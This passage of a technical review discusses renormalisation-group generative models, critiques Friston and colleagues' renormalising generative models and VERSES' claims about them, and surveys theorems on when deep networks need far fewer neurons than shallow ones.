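The first test used Ising chains of 1,024 spins with correlation lengths of 32, 64, 128 and 256. The network had a 25-site window, and six halvings reduced the grid to 16 sites. At that scale, a correlation length of 256 spans 4 sites, and the window covers the whole chain. The RG model reproduced the exact correlations in every case. An ordinary flow model with the same window deviated substantially from them at distances longer than the window.

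In the second test, each configuration was the sum of three long waves with random heights and positions, plus small independent fluctuations at each site. The waves completed one, two and three cycles across the 1,024 sites, so correlations did not decay with distance. The RG model reproduced both the waves and the fluctuations, while the ordinary local model could not keep the waves coherent.

The third test used 64 × 64 pixel images of faces. With patches 32 pixels wide, the RG model produced reasonably coherent faces and the ordinary local model did not. Masuki and Ashida plotted the FID for patches 32, 48 and 64 pixels wide without listing the values. The RG model's score was substantially lower at every width and varied little. The ordinary model's score barely improved as the patches widened, even when they covered the whole image.

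A limited view cannot explain the ordinary model's poor score at the largest patch size. Masuki and Ashida conclude that generating one scale at a time also makes the velocity easier to learn. Another possible reason is that the RG model used a separate network for each of its three grids, whereas the ordinary model had only one network. Comparing models with equal numbers of parameters would help to separate the two explanations.

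At 256 × 256 pixels, Masuki and Ashida trained both models on 5,000 faces and judged the results by eye, without computing an FID. The RG model's faces were again more coherent than the ordinary model's, but worse than the faces it generated at 64 pixels. Distant parts of a face often didn't match; for example, the two eyes could differ in shape or direction.

They suspect that the second assumption fails here. On the coarsest grid, the network's input covers the entire face, but that grid is too coarse to fix details such as the shape of an eye. The generator sets those on finer grids, and on the finest one each patch spans only an eighth of the image's width. A patch around one eye may then contain too little information for the generator to match it to the other. Masuki and Ashida propose supplying global attributes from a separate model, which would restore coherence, but the method would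 no longer rely on local information alone.

### Scientific applications

Noor, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) applied the 2025 diffusion model to cosmology in *Learning cosmic web environments with diffusion models*. Simulating how dark matter clusters takes a lot of computation, and some analyses need thousands of simulations. Noor and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 density maps of 32 × 32 pixels, taken from 64 simulated volumes. The average power spectrum of the generated maps matched that of the simulations to within about 2%. The distribution of densities and a statistic that involves three waves at a time also matched closely.

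These tests compare the model with the simulations themselves, so they show that the model is accurate, but not that its RG schedule is the reason. Noor and colleagues were mainly interested in what the network learns. They found that its attention layers respond to recognisable structures, such as dense clusters and empty voids, mostly at intermediate and large scales.

The models so far generate static configurations. Yasuda and Bischoff (2026) extend the approach to systems that change over time, such as the atmosphere, in *A Renormalization-Group Hierarchy of Stochastic Effective Dynamics Learned Through Path Integrals*. They use the same process to blur the system's state at each moment and add noise to it, then train one network to predict how the state evolves at any chosen scale.

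The best prediction combines the average effect of the fine-scale dynamics on the coarse state with a correction that partly subtracts the noise in the current state, because that noise will not recur at the next moment. The size of the correction depends on the score, which a generator also needs to restore fine detail. The same network can therefore simulate a system at a coarse scale, generate whole sequences from noise, or run a coarse simulation and then fill in the detail.

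The method treats the random disturbances at successive moments as independent, although neighbouring ones share a noise term. The correction accounts for only the predictable part of this dependence. The method also keeps the grid the same size at every scale, so it doesn't get the saving that Masuki and Ashida get by shrinking it.

Yasuda and Bischoff test the method on a fluid driven by a regular force and on the Lorenz-96 model, a simplified atmosphere with fast and slow variables. They compare two ways of obtaining the score. The first differentiates the probability that the network assigns to a whole sequence. The second, which requires less computation, trains an extra output to estimate the noise.

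## The claim that scale-free models can serve as universal generative models

The generators in the last two sections suit particular kinds of data, such as fields on a grid, proteins or photographs. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2025) argue that a single form of model, the renormalising generative model (RGM), can be used for images, video, sound and action.

### The argument

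The reasoning is spread over their introduction and a dedication to the physicist Hermann Haken. It comes down to five steps:

1. Any random dynamical system whose parts are sparsely coupled is renormalisable, so coarse-graining gives a description of the same form.
2. A model that reproduces the process behind the data must therefore be renormalisable as well.
3. Inference can meet this requirement, because one rule for updating probabilities applies at every level and only the parameters change. A model built from such levels can in principle generate data at any scale and infer their causes.
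4. Scale invariance is closely related to universality.
5. One model form can therefore serve as a universal generative model.

They cite Friston's earlier work on Markov blankets for the first step. The Markov blanket of a part is the set of variables that separates it from everything else. Once we know those variables, knowing the rest of the system adds nothing to what we know about that part. They also quote Lin and colleagues' claim that deep networks can be more efficient on hierarchical data. They state the fourth step in half a sentence, without deriving it. In the dedication, Friston adds that if the world behaves as Haken described, with slow large-scale patterns governing fast small-scale ones, then any suitable model of it will have the same scale invariance.

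"Universal" here describes the form of the model and the procedure for learning it. Each application still needs its own model, learned from its own data.

### Active inference

RGMs belong to active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as a single problem of inference. A generative model specifies how hidden states s cause observations o. Inference consists of finding a distribution Q(s) over the hidden states that minimises the variational free energy

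F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like Li and Wang's training objective, F is an upper bound, in this case on −ln P(o). Adjusting Q to lower F brings it closer to the correct inference, and adjusting the model to lower F tends to make the observations more probable. For actions, the framework scores the predicted consequences of each option, favouring preferred outcomes and informative observations.

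### States, paths and parents

All hidden variables in an RGM are discrete. At each level, every group of variables has a state and a path, and the path determines the rule by which the state changes. The table entry B_ijh is the probability of moving from state j to state i under path h.

A state at one level sets the probabilities for the initial states and paths of the groups below it. Those groups then go through a short sequence of steps, usually two, before the higher state changes. In a model with three levels, one top-level state therefore covers four steps at the bottom. In a model of a film, a top-level state represents a short event, and the lower levels specify what happens at each place and moment.

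Each group has exactly one parent at the level above, which keeps the tables small. If a variable has 10 possible values and each potential parent has 100, the table has 1,000 entries with one parent and 100,000 with two. The drawback is that groups with different parents can be correlated only through levels further up. Li and Wang's disentanglers remove this limitation, but an RGM has no counterpart to them above the pixel level.

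The model learns by counting how often each state coincides with each observation. If a state has coincided with a white pixel nine times and a black one once, the model gives white a probability of 90%. When the state is uncertain, the model divides the count among the possible states. Friston and colleagues also use what they call active learning, which adds a count only to the extent that it makes the table of counts more informative about which states go with which observations.

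### Growing the structure

The numbers of levels, groups and states also come from the data. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. Measure the mutual information between every pair of variables, and put variables that share a lot of it into the same group.
2. Give each distinct pattern that occurs within a group its own state.
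3. Record which states follow one another. If a state has more than one successor, add a path for each extra one.
4. Pass each group's state and path upward at regular intervals, usually every second step. These summaries are the data for the next level.
5. Repeat until only one group remains.

Finding the best groups exactly would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. The code instead computes the principal eigenvector of the mutual information matrix, groups the variables with the largest entries, removes them and repeats the process on the rest. In *From pixels to planning*, the groups were blocks of neighbouring pixels or sound frequencies. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) later introduced grouping by mutual information, which removes the need to specify which variables are neighbours, and limited each group to 32 variables.

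Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the second step with a pair of binary variables that takes the values (0,0), (0,1), (0,1), (1,1). These values contain three distinct patterns, so the sequence of states is 1, 2, 2, 3. State 1 is always followed by state 2, but state 2 is followed once by itself and once by state 3, so the compression uses two paths. The first contains the moves 1→2 and 2→2, and the second contains 2→3.

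The group passes two summaries up to the next level, one for every second time step. The first combines state 1 with the first path and expands into states 1 and 2. The second combines state 2 with the second path and expands into states 2 and 3. The next level therefore has half as many time steps, but the two summaries together restore the original sequence exactly.

Unlike ordinary coarse-graining, this procedure at first keeps all the information, which is possible because a group never needs more states than there are distinct patterns in the training data. The tables stay small at every level if the training set is small, but could grow very large as it grows. Friston and colleagues therefore build the structure from a few examples and then use counting to adapt it to more.

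### Handwritten digits

The first demonstration uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Friston and colleagues enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and divided them into small blocks. They described each block by the strengths of its main patterns of variation, rounding each strength to one of seven levels. They then built the model's structure from the first 13 images of each digit, which took a few seconds on a personal computer. A top level linked the 130 stored images to the ten digits.

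At this stage the tables contain only zeros and ones, so any image with an unfamiliar pattern has a probability of zero. To allow for variation, they added 1/16 to every entry. A column with a single 1 and six zeros then gives the stored value a probability of 74% and each of the others about 4%. They then presented 10,000 labelled images once each. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) note in the preprint of the paper that active learning used only about a fifth of these. Performance improved little after the first 5,000 images had been presented.

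The model classified 95.1% of new images correctly. It also estimates how probable each image is, and it classified 99.8% of the more probable half of the test images correctly. Accuracy on the other half must have been about 90.4%.

Friston and colleagues describe the higher figure as state-of-the-art accuracy on a self-selected subset. Selecting the easiest images generally raises a classifier's accuracy, so a fair comparison would also score other methods on their own best half. Convolutional networks passed 99% on the whole test set in the 1990s, though with all 60,000 training images. The demonstration does not include a conventional network trained on the same 10,000 images, or on the roughly 2,000 that the RGM used.

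### Films, birdsong and jazz

The next demonstrations use data that change over time. Four of the five recordings are of a dove flapping its wings, a robin feeding and preening, a crossbill calling twice, and a jazz pianist. The fifth is an artificial film of a ball whose movements follow the Lorenz equations, a simple, chaotic model of convection.

| Recording | Material used to build the structure | Covered by one top-level state | Top-level states |
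|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 64 frames (two wingbeats) | 4 frames | 8 |
| Chaotic ball | 512 frames | 8 frames | 64 |
| Robin | 128 frames | 8 frames | 16 |
| Crossbill | 8 seconds | 1 second | 8 |
| Jazz piano | 36 seconds | 2.24 seconds (one bar) | 16 |

Dividing the second column by the third gives the number of segments in each recording. The dove recording has 16 segments, twice the number of states, because the second wingbeat repeats the first. In the other four cases, the number of segments equals the number of states, so no segment occurred twice. The top level of these models is a list of the recording's segments, and any further saving comes from patterns that recur at lower levels.

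This limits what the models can generate. The crossbill model produced 32 seconds of song by running through its eight events and then restarting at an event chosen at random. Friston and colleagues judge the result indistinguishable from a real bird making varied calls. The jazz model played to the end of its 16 bars and then returned to the beginning or the middle. It had learned these transitions from further excerpts. In both cases the order of the segments is new, but the segments come from the recording.

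The models could also complete missing material. When the dove model received only one quarter of the picture, it filled in the rest by the sixth frame. The robin model followed the bird's movements through four hidden frames. Friston and colleagues used a second set of 512 frames to train the chaotic-ball model on how the 64 events follow one another. After 128 frames of input, it generated plausible chaotic motion for another 128 frames with the input obscured.

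All of these tests used material from the training recordings. They show that an RGM can store a recording, recognise parts of it and fill gaps, which is much easier than producing new faces or proteins. The digit results are better evidence of generalisation, since the test images were new.

### Simple games

Friston and colleagues built simplified versions of two video games, Pong and Breakout, to show that the same model form can control actions. Their Pong screen is a grid of 12 × 9 locations, each containing background, the ball or one of three parts of the paddle.

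Random paddle movements produced 21,280 frames. The model was built from 1,024 of these, made up of sequences that began and ended with a hit and contained no misses. Building it took about 18 seconds. The model has 233 top-level states for 256 four-frame segments, so a few segments recurred, and each state has up to three possible successors.

The model can predict only successful play because its training data contain nothing else. To plan, it works backwards from events that include a hit to identify which events can lead to them. The model, which has no variable for the player's actions, predicts where the paddle will be, and a controller selects the movement that best matches the prediction. In 512 frames of play, the system never missed the ball, even though its movements were partly random.

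Breakout was harder because the ball reappears at a random position after each miss and the rows of targets gradually disappear. With 2,048 selected frames, the model sometimes missed the ball but recovered once the game reached a situation it recognised.

This method needs more experience than the 1,024 frames it selects, which are only about 5% of the 21,280 frames of random Pong that had to be generated. Random play must also produce successful sequences often enough to learn from, which is less likely in games where success requires a long series of correct moves.

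In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston and colleagues make this selection part of the learning procedure. The procedure first determines the structure from random play. It then counts only episodes that include a reward, removes states that do not lead to one, and rules out transitions to states that bring a penalty. Finally, the agent plays for itself and continues to learn. They tested this on one small arcade game.

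Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their models are "brittle" because they do not respond to events they have never encountered. They compare this to learning to ride a bicycle by remembering only the successful attempts, which gives a rider no guidance after a fall. The models also cannot predict how a scene would look if a hidden object moved in front of the one covering it, because they store local patterns rather than separate objects. Friston and colleagues conclude that the models "may or may not be useful in certain application domains", a far more cautious claim than that they can serve as universal models.

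### Claims about efficiency

Friston and colleagues decline to benchmark any of the examples because, they say, active inference aims to maximise model evidence and theirs is "not a machine learning paper". They nevertheless call it "self-evident" that their methods generally need fewer examples than existing machine-learning schemes. They do not test this in any of the demonstrations by training another method on the same data.

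Friston is chief scientist of VERSES, a company that plans to offer RGMs to software developers, and nine of the paper's ten authors list its research lab as an affiliation. VERSES claimed 99% accuracy on MNIST with 90% less data in its announcement, *A More Versatile, Efficient, Physics Foundation for Next-Gen AI*. The accuracy figure applies only to the easier half of the test images, and using 10,000 images instead of 60,000 is a reduction of 83%, not 90%.

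VERSES also called RGMs a "universal architecture" and listed natural language processing among the tasks it said the paper demonstrates. The paper raises the possibility of applying RGMs to language but explicitly leaves it aside. Gabriel René, the chief executive, suggested that RGMs could be the "one method to rule them all". In the same announcement, VERSES acknowledged that the findings needed further validation and promised papers with results on MNIST and Atari games.

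### The 2026 reconstruction

Zaghw and colleagues, including Friston, translated the main routines from MATLAB into Python and compared the two versions on a simplified Pong and a simulated drone that watches a moving object. The Python code passed all the tests, and most numbers agreed to within one part in ten million. One exception was the grouping of variables in Pong, where Python's own routine closely matched 51 of 58 groups, but the agent's behaviour did not change.

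The translation also brought out several differences between the published equations and the original code.

| Published equations | Original code |
|---|---|
| Average the logarithms of uncertain probabilities | Takes the logarithm of the average probability |
| Infer a state from earlier and later observations | Predicts the state from the past, then corrects it with the current observation |
| Choose a structure by comparing candidate models | Builds a structure directly from the observed patterns |
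| Allow each level to pass probabilities upward | Passes up a single definite state and path when building the structure |

The first difference affects how much weight the model gives to uncertain entries in its tables. Suppose the true probability of an observation is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The code uses the logarithm of the average, 0.5. The equations require averaging the two logarithms instead, which gives the logarithm of 0.3. The equations therefore penalise this uncertainty and the code does not, although the two methods nearly agree once the counts are large and the inferred states are nearly certain.

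The third difference matters more for the argument from renormalisation. In the published theory, free energy determines which structure is best. The code gives every distinct pattern its own state without comparing alternative structures, so the demonstrations do not test whether minimising free energy would produce the same hierarchy.

Zaghw and colleagues state that their tests show the translation is faithful to the original code, but are "not independent validation" of RGMs. Where the code approximates the equations, the translation uses the same approximation. Two years after the preprint, they still list benchmarks against task-specific methods as a next step. They also leave for future work a formal account of structure learning as a renormalisation group procedure.

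## What a shallow network must pay to match a deep one

Theorem 2 shows that an inference can be split into steps, but not that merging those steps requires a larger network. Merging them did not require one in the example with three observed bits, but mathematicians have proved that some other functions need a vastly larger network when their steps are merged.

### Flattening cost

To flatten a network f is to replace it with one that has fewer hidden layers and computes nearly the same function. Lin and colleagues define the cost in neurons as

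C_n(f, ℓ, ε) = min N_n(g) / N_n(f),

where N_n counts hidden neurons and the minimum runs over all networks g that have ℓ hidden layers and differ from f by at most ε. The cost in connections, C_s, has the same form but counts nonzero weights. If either cost is greater than 1, flattening makes the network larger in that respect.

The size a shallow network needs to match a deep one depends on ℓ, ε and how we measure the difference between their outputs. We can use the largest error over a region or the average error over a distribution of inputs. Several of the results below hold for one measure but fail for another.

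### Multiplying n numbers

Lin and colleagues' main example is multiplication. Their four-neuron gate for two numbers, written out in full, is

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ₂.

Each combination of signs appears once, and the sign in front of each σ is the product of the two signs inside. The same pattern multiplies n numbers:

x₁x₂…xₙ ≈ c Σ s₁s₂…sₙ σ(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ).

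Here c is a constant, and the sum covers all 2ⁿ ways of setting each s to +1 or −1. Expanding σ as a power series shows why this works. A term that lacks one of the variables, say x₁, has the same value for s₁ = +1 and s₁ = −1. The factor s₁ in front gives the two copies opposite signs, so they cancel. Only terms that contain every variable survive, and the lowest-order one is the product itself. Shrinking the inputs makes the higher-order terms negligible.

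So 2ⁿ neurons are enough for one hidden layer, and Lin and colleagues prove that fewer are not. Let a_ij be the weight from input i to neuron j. Differentiating the output with respect to every input in a set S multiplies neuron j's contribution by the product of the weights a_ij for the inputs in S. These products form a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets and a column for each neuron. For the four-neuron gate, the table is:

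| Set S | σ(u + v) | σ(−u − v) | σ(u − v) | σ(−u + v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| v | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| u and v | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

No row is a combination of the others. The proof shows that this holds for every network with one hidden layer whose power series matches the product up to degree n:

1. Suppose that some combination of rows added up to zero, and let s be the size of the largest sets in it.
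2. Multiply each column by its neuron's output weight and by the (n − s)th power of the neuron's weighted input, then add up the columns.
3. The smaller sets contribute nothing, because the network has no terms of degree below n.
4. Each of the largest sets contributes a multiple of the product of the inputs outside it. These products are all different, so they cannot cancel, which contradicts the assumption.

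A table with 2ⁿ independent rows must have at least 2ⁿ columns, so the network needs at least 2ⁿ neurons.

A deep network can instead multiply the numbers in pairs. Each gate uses four neurons to replace two numbers with their product, so multiplying n numbers takes n − 1 gates, or 4(n − 1) neurons.

| Numbers to multiply | Neurons in one hidden layer | Neurons in a tree of gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
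| 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 256 | 28 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 60 |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 124 |

Flattening the last tree multiplies its size by about 35 million. (Lin and colleagues give the tree for 32 numbers as "4n = 160" neurons, which is an arithmetic slip.)

### One more layer

The tree for 32 numbers has five hidden layers. In *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) ask how many neurons a network needs with more than one hidden layer but fewer than the full tree. They divide the numbers into groups, multiply each group with the 2ⁿ formula in the first hidden layer, and repeat this with the results in each later layer. With two hidden layers, 32 numbers make eight groups of four, which take 8 × 16 = 128 neurons. Multiplying the eight results takes another 2⁸ = 256. The table gives the totals for the best choice of equal groups.

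| Hidden layers | 32 numbers | 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 billion | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 2 | 384 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 144 | 102,400 |
| 5 | 124 | 4,992 |
| 10 | | 4,092 |

For 32 numbers, adding the second hidden layer achieves almost all of the reduction in neurons. In general, a network with k hidden layers needs at most about 2^(n^(1/k)) neurons, apart from a factor that grows more slowly. Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that this is close to the true minimum, but they prove a matching lower bound only for one hidden layer. If the conjecture holds, a network with about a thousand neurons per layer needs at least log₁₀ n hidden layers, which is only six for a million inputs.

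They also trained networks of various shapes to multiply 20 numbers between 0 and 2. The width needed for a good fit fell rapidly with depth, in line with the formula. This supports the conjecture only indirectly, because training may fail to find a small network that exists.

### What the 2ⁿ theorem assumes

The inputs must be real numbers. A product of bits equals 1 only if every bit is 1, and a single neuron can check this. With the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the neuron computes

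σ[β(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − n + ½)].

For β = 50, the expression in square brackets is 25 if all the bits are 1 and −25 or less otherwise, so the output is within 10⁻¹⁰ of the correct answer. For 32 bits, this one neuron replaces the 124 neurons in the tree.

The theorem also concerns unlimited accuracy. Rolnick and Tegmark replace the matching of power series with a more practical measure, the largest error over a bounded region, and again find a minimum of 2ⁿ neurons. But their result applies only to networks whose error can be made arbitrarily small by changing the weights alone, so it gives no minimum for a fixed error of, say, 1%. It also excludes ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and need more and more neurons to approximate a curved function as the permitted error shrinks.

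A network with two hidden layers can multiply many numbers to a fixed accuracy without being exponentially large. In *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020), the first layer approximates the logarithm of each factor and the second approximates the exponential of the sum of those logarithms.

Approximating a product can be trivial if only average error matters. The product of 32 numbers drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 has a mean square of (1/3)³², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a network that always outputs zero has almost no error on average. Widening the range to ±√3 raises the mean square to 1, but it also makes the function very steep near the corners, where its slope with respect to each input reaches about 25 million.

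The tree does, however, have a practical advantage in numerical precision. A shallow network with n inputs has to shrink them by some factor and enlarge its output by the nth power of that factor. If it shrinks 32 inputs tenfold, it has to enlarge the output by 10³², but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. Each gate in the tree takes two numbers, so shrinking them tenfold means enlarging its output only a hundredfold.

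Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, prove a lower bound for every depth, but it too depends on unlimited accuracy. Their network receives n bits, each of which switches one prime number on or off, and outputs the square root of the product of the primes that are on. The input 1, 0, 1 selects 2 and 5, for example, and gives √10. A ReLU network with n + 1 layers of constant width computes this exactly. Any network of depth d and width w that does so must satisfy

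w^d ≥ constant × 2ⁿ.

For 100 bits, this means a width of about 1,000 with ten layers and about 10¹⁵ with two. The proof counts paths through the network. For any input, the output is a sum of the products of weights along some of the paths, and a network with d layers of width w has at most about w^d paths. The 2ⁿ possible outputs are independent (no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals zero), so the network must have at least 2ⁿ paths. But if the first N binary digits of the answer are enough, constant-depth circuits of size polynomial in n and N can compute them.

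### Networks without nonlinear functions

Lin and colleagues find that flattening can make even linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, less efficient. A single matrix with no hidden neurons can always replace the layers, but it may have many more nonzero weights.

The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, is the classic example of depth saving weights. For a signal of n samples, it takes log₂ n stages, and each of the n outputs of a stage depends on two inputs, for a total of 2n log₂ n weights. Doing the same transform in one layer takes a matrix of n² weights. For n = 1,024, the matrix has 1,048,576 weights, about 51 times as many as the 20,480 in the staged version.

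An n × n matrix of rank k can also be written with fewer weights, as the product of an n × k matrix and a k × n matrix. Together these have 2nk weights, so flattening them into a single matrix with n² weights multiplies the number of weights by n/(2k). With n = 1,000 and k = 10, this factor is again 50.

The third example is the product of two sparse random matrices, in which each entry is nonzero with probability p. Flattening costs on average

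[1 − (1 − p²)ⁿ] / 2p.

For p = 0.01, the ratio of the flat network's size to the deep network's approaches 50 as n grows. It is 32 for n = 10,000, 4.8 for n = 1,000 and 0.5 for n = 100, where the flat network is smaller.

The coarse-graining steps from earlier sections gain much less from depth. Averaging an image over 16 × 16 blocks takes one weight per pixel in a single step and 1.33 in four successive averagings over 2 × 2 blocks. But splitting a 1,024 × 1,024 image into Haar wavelets benefits from stages, because it keeps the detail at every scale. It takes 31 weights per pixel in one step and about 5.3 in stages, if finished coefficients can skip the remaining layers.

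In Lin and colleagues' last linear example, the network multiplies an n × n input matrix M by a fixed matrix N. Each of the n² outputs depends on n inputs, so the flat network has n³ weights. A deep network using fast matrix multiplication needs only about n^ω weights. The best known exponent ω was 2.373 in 2017, which meant that flattening increased the number of weights by a factor of at least n^0.627.

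In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with ω = 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for it. This raises the estimated flattening cost to n^0.75. For n = 1,000, the estimate rises from 76 to 178, ignoring constant factors.

In November, OpenAI proved that no method has a smaller exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports a proof that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. No general method can therefore raise the estimate further. But this bound treats both matrices as variable, whereas Lin and colleagues build N into the weights. A network designed for one particular N can do better. If N is the matrix of the Fourier transform, the flattening cost is n/(2 log₂ n), which exceeds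 n^0.75 for very large n.

### Functions that oscillate

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proves a separation that holds at a fixed average error. It rests on the difference between adding functions and composing them. Take the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU neurons compute it as

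2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

Applying the tent function to its own output gives two triangles, and each further application doubles the number of triangles. A deep network can apply the function twenty times with 40 neurons, producing a zigzag with 1,048,576 straight pieces. A single hidden layer of N ReLU neurons can produce at most N + 1 pieces, so it needs over a million neurons to produce the same zigzag.

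By the general theorem, for every whole number k there is a function that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons has an average error of at least 1/64 on that function over inputs between 0 and 1.

Telgarsky proves this by counting how often a function crosses the value ½. A network with k layers and m neurons produces at most 2(2m/k)^k crossings along any line. Because k is in the exponent and m is only in the base, adding layers raises this limit much faster than adding neurons. The deep function crosses ½ so often that a shallow approximation stays on one side through most of the oscillations, and is therefore on the wrong side about half the time.

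The theorem guarantees that the deep network is smaller only at great depth. For k = 10 it rules out shallow networks of up to 1,024 neurons, but the deep network has 3,012. The guarantee begins at k = 13, where the deep network has 4,402 layers. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the theorem also concerns approximation, not optimisation, so training need not find the deep solution.

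The zigzag is also an unlikely target for renormalisation, because repeated coarse-graining averages out small differences, whereas each application of the tent function doubles them. After twenty applications, changing the input by one part in a million can move the output from 0 to 1.

Eldan and Shamir proved in 2016 that two hidden layers can have an exponential advantage over one. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) summarises the result and its conditions. The proof uses a function that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin and oscillates as this distance grows. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can compute the square of each of the d inputs, and the second can compute the oscillation from the sum of these squares, which is the squared distance. A network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with d, whatever its weights.

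The proof uses a heavy-tailed distribution of inputs, which places some probability very far from the origin. This choice matters, because Hsu and colleagues showed that if the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy. Neither result settles the question for photographs, whose pixels are strongly correlated.

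### Functions shaped like a tree

The functions that Poggio and colleagues consider are closer to the argument from hierarchical data. These are the hierarchically local functions described earlier, in which each step combines only two values. Suppose that each step has m continuous derivatives of limited size, and that the network's largest error must be below ε. Up to constants, a deep network with the same tree structure needs

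(n − 1) ε^(−2/m)

neurons. A network with one hidden layer needs ε^(−n/m) to approximate every function of n variables with the same smoothness. For m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give the following numbers.

| Inputs | One hidden layer | Matching deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 30 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 16 | 10⁸ | 150 |
| 32 | 10¹⁶ | 310 |

The deep formula contains n only as a factor because each step involves only two variables, however many inputs there are in total.

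The comparison isn't quite fair, because the neuron count for shallow networks is the best possible for the whole class of smooth functions of n variables. Tree-shaped functions are a small subset of that class, and a shallow network might approximate them with far fewer neurons. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that a lower bound requires at least one tree-shaped function that is hard for shallow networks, and they cite several examples, including Telgarsky's.

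They also prove their own result for functions composed of two steps, but its bounds do not establish a gap between shallow and deep networks. With N neurons, the shallow network's error is at least about 2^(−N/(n−1)), and the deep network's error is at most about N^(−4/n). The lower bound shrinks much faster than the upper bound. For n = 8 and N = 700, they are about 10⁻³⁰ and 0.04, so the theorem does not rule out the shallow network being more accurate.

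A function with a natural tree structure may not need a network shaped like that tree. The obvious way to find the maximum of n numbers is a knockout tournament, which takes log₂ n rounds. One hidden layer of ReLU neurons cannot compute the maximum of even three numbers exactly. Safran reports that two hidden layers are enough for up to ten numbers, contrary to an earlier conjecture that they could not handle five. As of August 2026, it was unknown whether two are enough for eleven or more.

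### An advantage for every additional layer

Until 2026, nobody had proved an exponential gap between two fixed depths if the shallower network had two or more hidden layers. Telgarsky's deep networks avoid this problem by growing deeper with k. Safran proves such a gap for every pair of neighbouring depths. For every k ≥ 2 there is a function of d inputs that a ReLU network with k hidden layers computes with a width of at most a constant times d⁴. With one hidden layer fewer, any network of width up to

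2^d / [2d(k − 1)]

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. Always answering ½ gives an error of 1/12, so the narrower network can at best halve the error of a constant guess. For 64 inputs and k = 3, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁶ neurons per layer, compared with a constant times 17 million.

The construction starts from a simple function with a single peak and adds one layer at a time:

1. Shrink the current function and place a copy near each of the 2^d corners of a cube.
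2. Shift the copies slightly so that no flat plane (strictly, a hyperplane) passes through more than d of them. One extra hidden layer is enough to send every copy back to the original function.
3. Consider a competing network with one layer too few. Each ReLU neuron in its first layer is linear except across one plane, so w neurons bend within at most wd copies.
4. On all the other copies, the first layer is linear and merges with the second. The competitor therefore faces the previous function with one layer fewer.

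Repeating the argument eventually leaves the competitor with no hidden layers, and a linear function cannot fit the peak.

To satisfy the second step, the copies must be exponentially small. Safran enlarges them again to keep the slope of the function at most 1, which moves all the inputs exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling can shift this extreme scale from the distance to the slope, but can't remove it. Telgarsky's zigzag also has an extreme scale, since its slope doubles with every application. Safran's second theorem avoids extreme scales. It shows that a network with two hidden layers needs an exponentially wide first layer to compute a certain function on an ordinary cube, but a network with three does not. The theorem covers only exact computation.

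### Why proofs for ordinary functions are hard to find

A result by Vardi and Shamir, which Safran describes, explains why the extreme scale is hard to remove. It links ReLU networks to threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 if a weighted sum of bits reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone proved that, for a function of moderate slope and inputs mostly at moderate distances, networks with three hidden layers are exponentially worse than networks of some greater fixed depth. This would also solve a long-standing open problem by proving that threshold circuits of some greater fixed depth have an advantage over those with two layers and arbitrary weights.

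Proving a lower bound meets a further obstacle if the shallower network has five or more hidden layers. Most known lower bounds for circuits rely on a property that is easy to check, common among random functions and absent from functions that small circuits compute. Razborov and Rudich showed that such a property could be used to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. But small threshold circuits with four layers can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. If this belief is right, no proof that relies on such a property can work for these networks.

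Krishnan and Mossel derive a related barrier for networks with yes-or-no outputs and weights of limited precision. Two ReLU neurons can imitate a threshold gate, because

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

equals 1 for whole numbers z ≥ 0 and 0 for z ≤ −1. Any function that is hard for ReLU networks is therefore also hard for threshold circuits of about half the depth. A proof that some explicit function of this kind needs a depth that grows with the number of inputs would go beyond anything known about threshold circuits. This is close to the practical case, since a digital photograph is a string of bits and a classifier's answer to "is this a cat?" is a single bit.

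These barriers limit what mathematicians can prove about depth, so the lack of theorems is not evidence that a network with five hidden layers would match one with fifty on photographs. The first open case is to separate networks with three hidden layers from those with two, for functions of moderate scale. Safran recommends starting there and knows of no major circuit problem that a proof would resolve.

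Another approach restricts how the network learns as well as its size. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a separation of this type for functions built from repeated quadratic steps.

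## Whether hierarchy in the data lets deep networks learn from fewer examples

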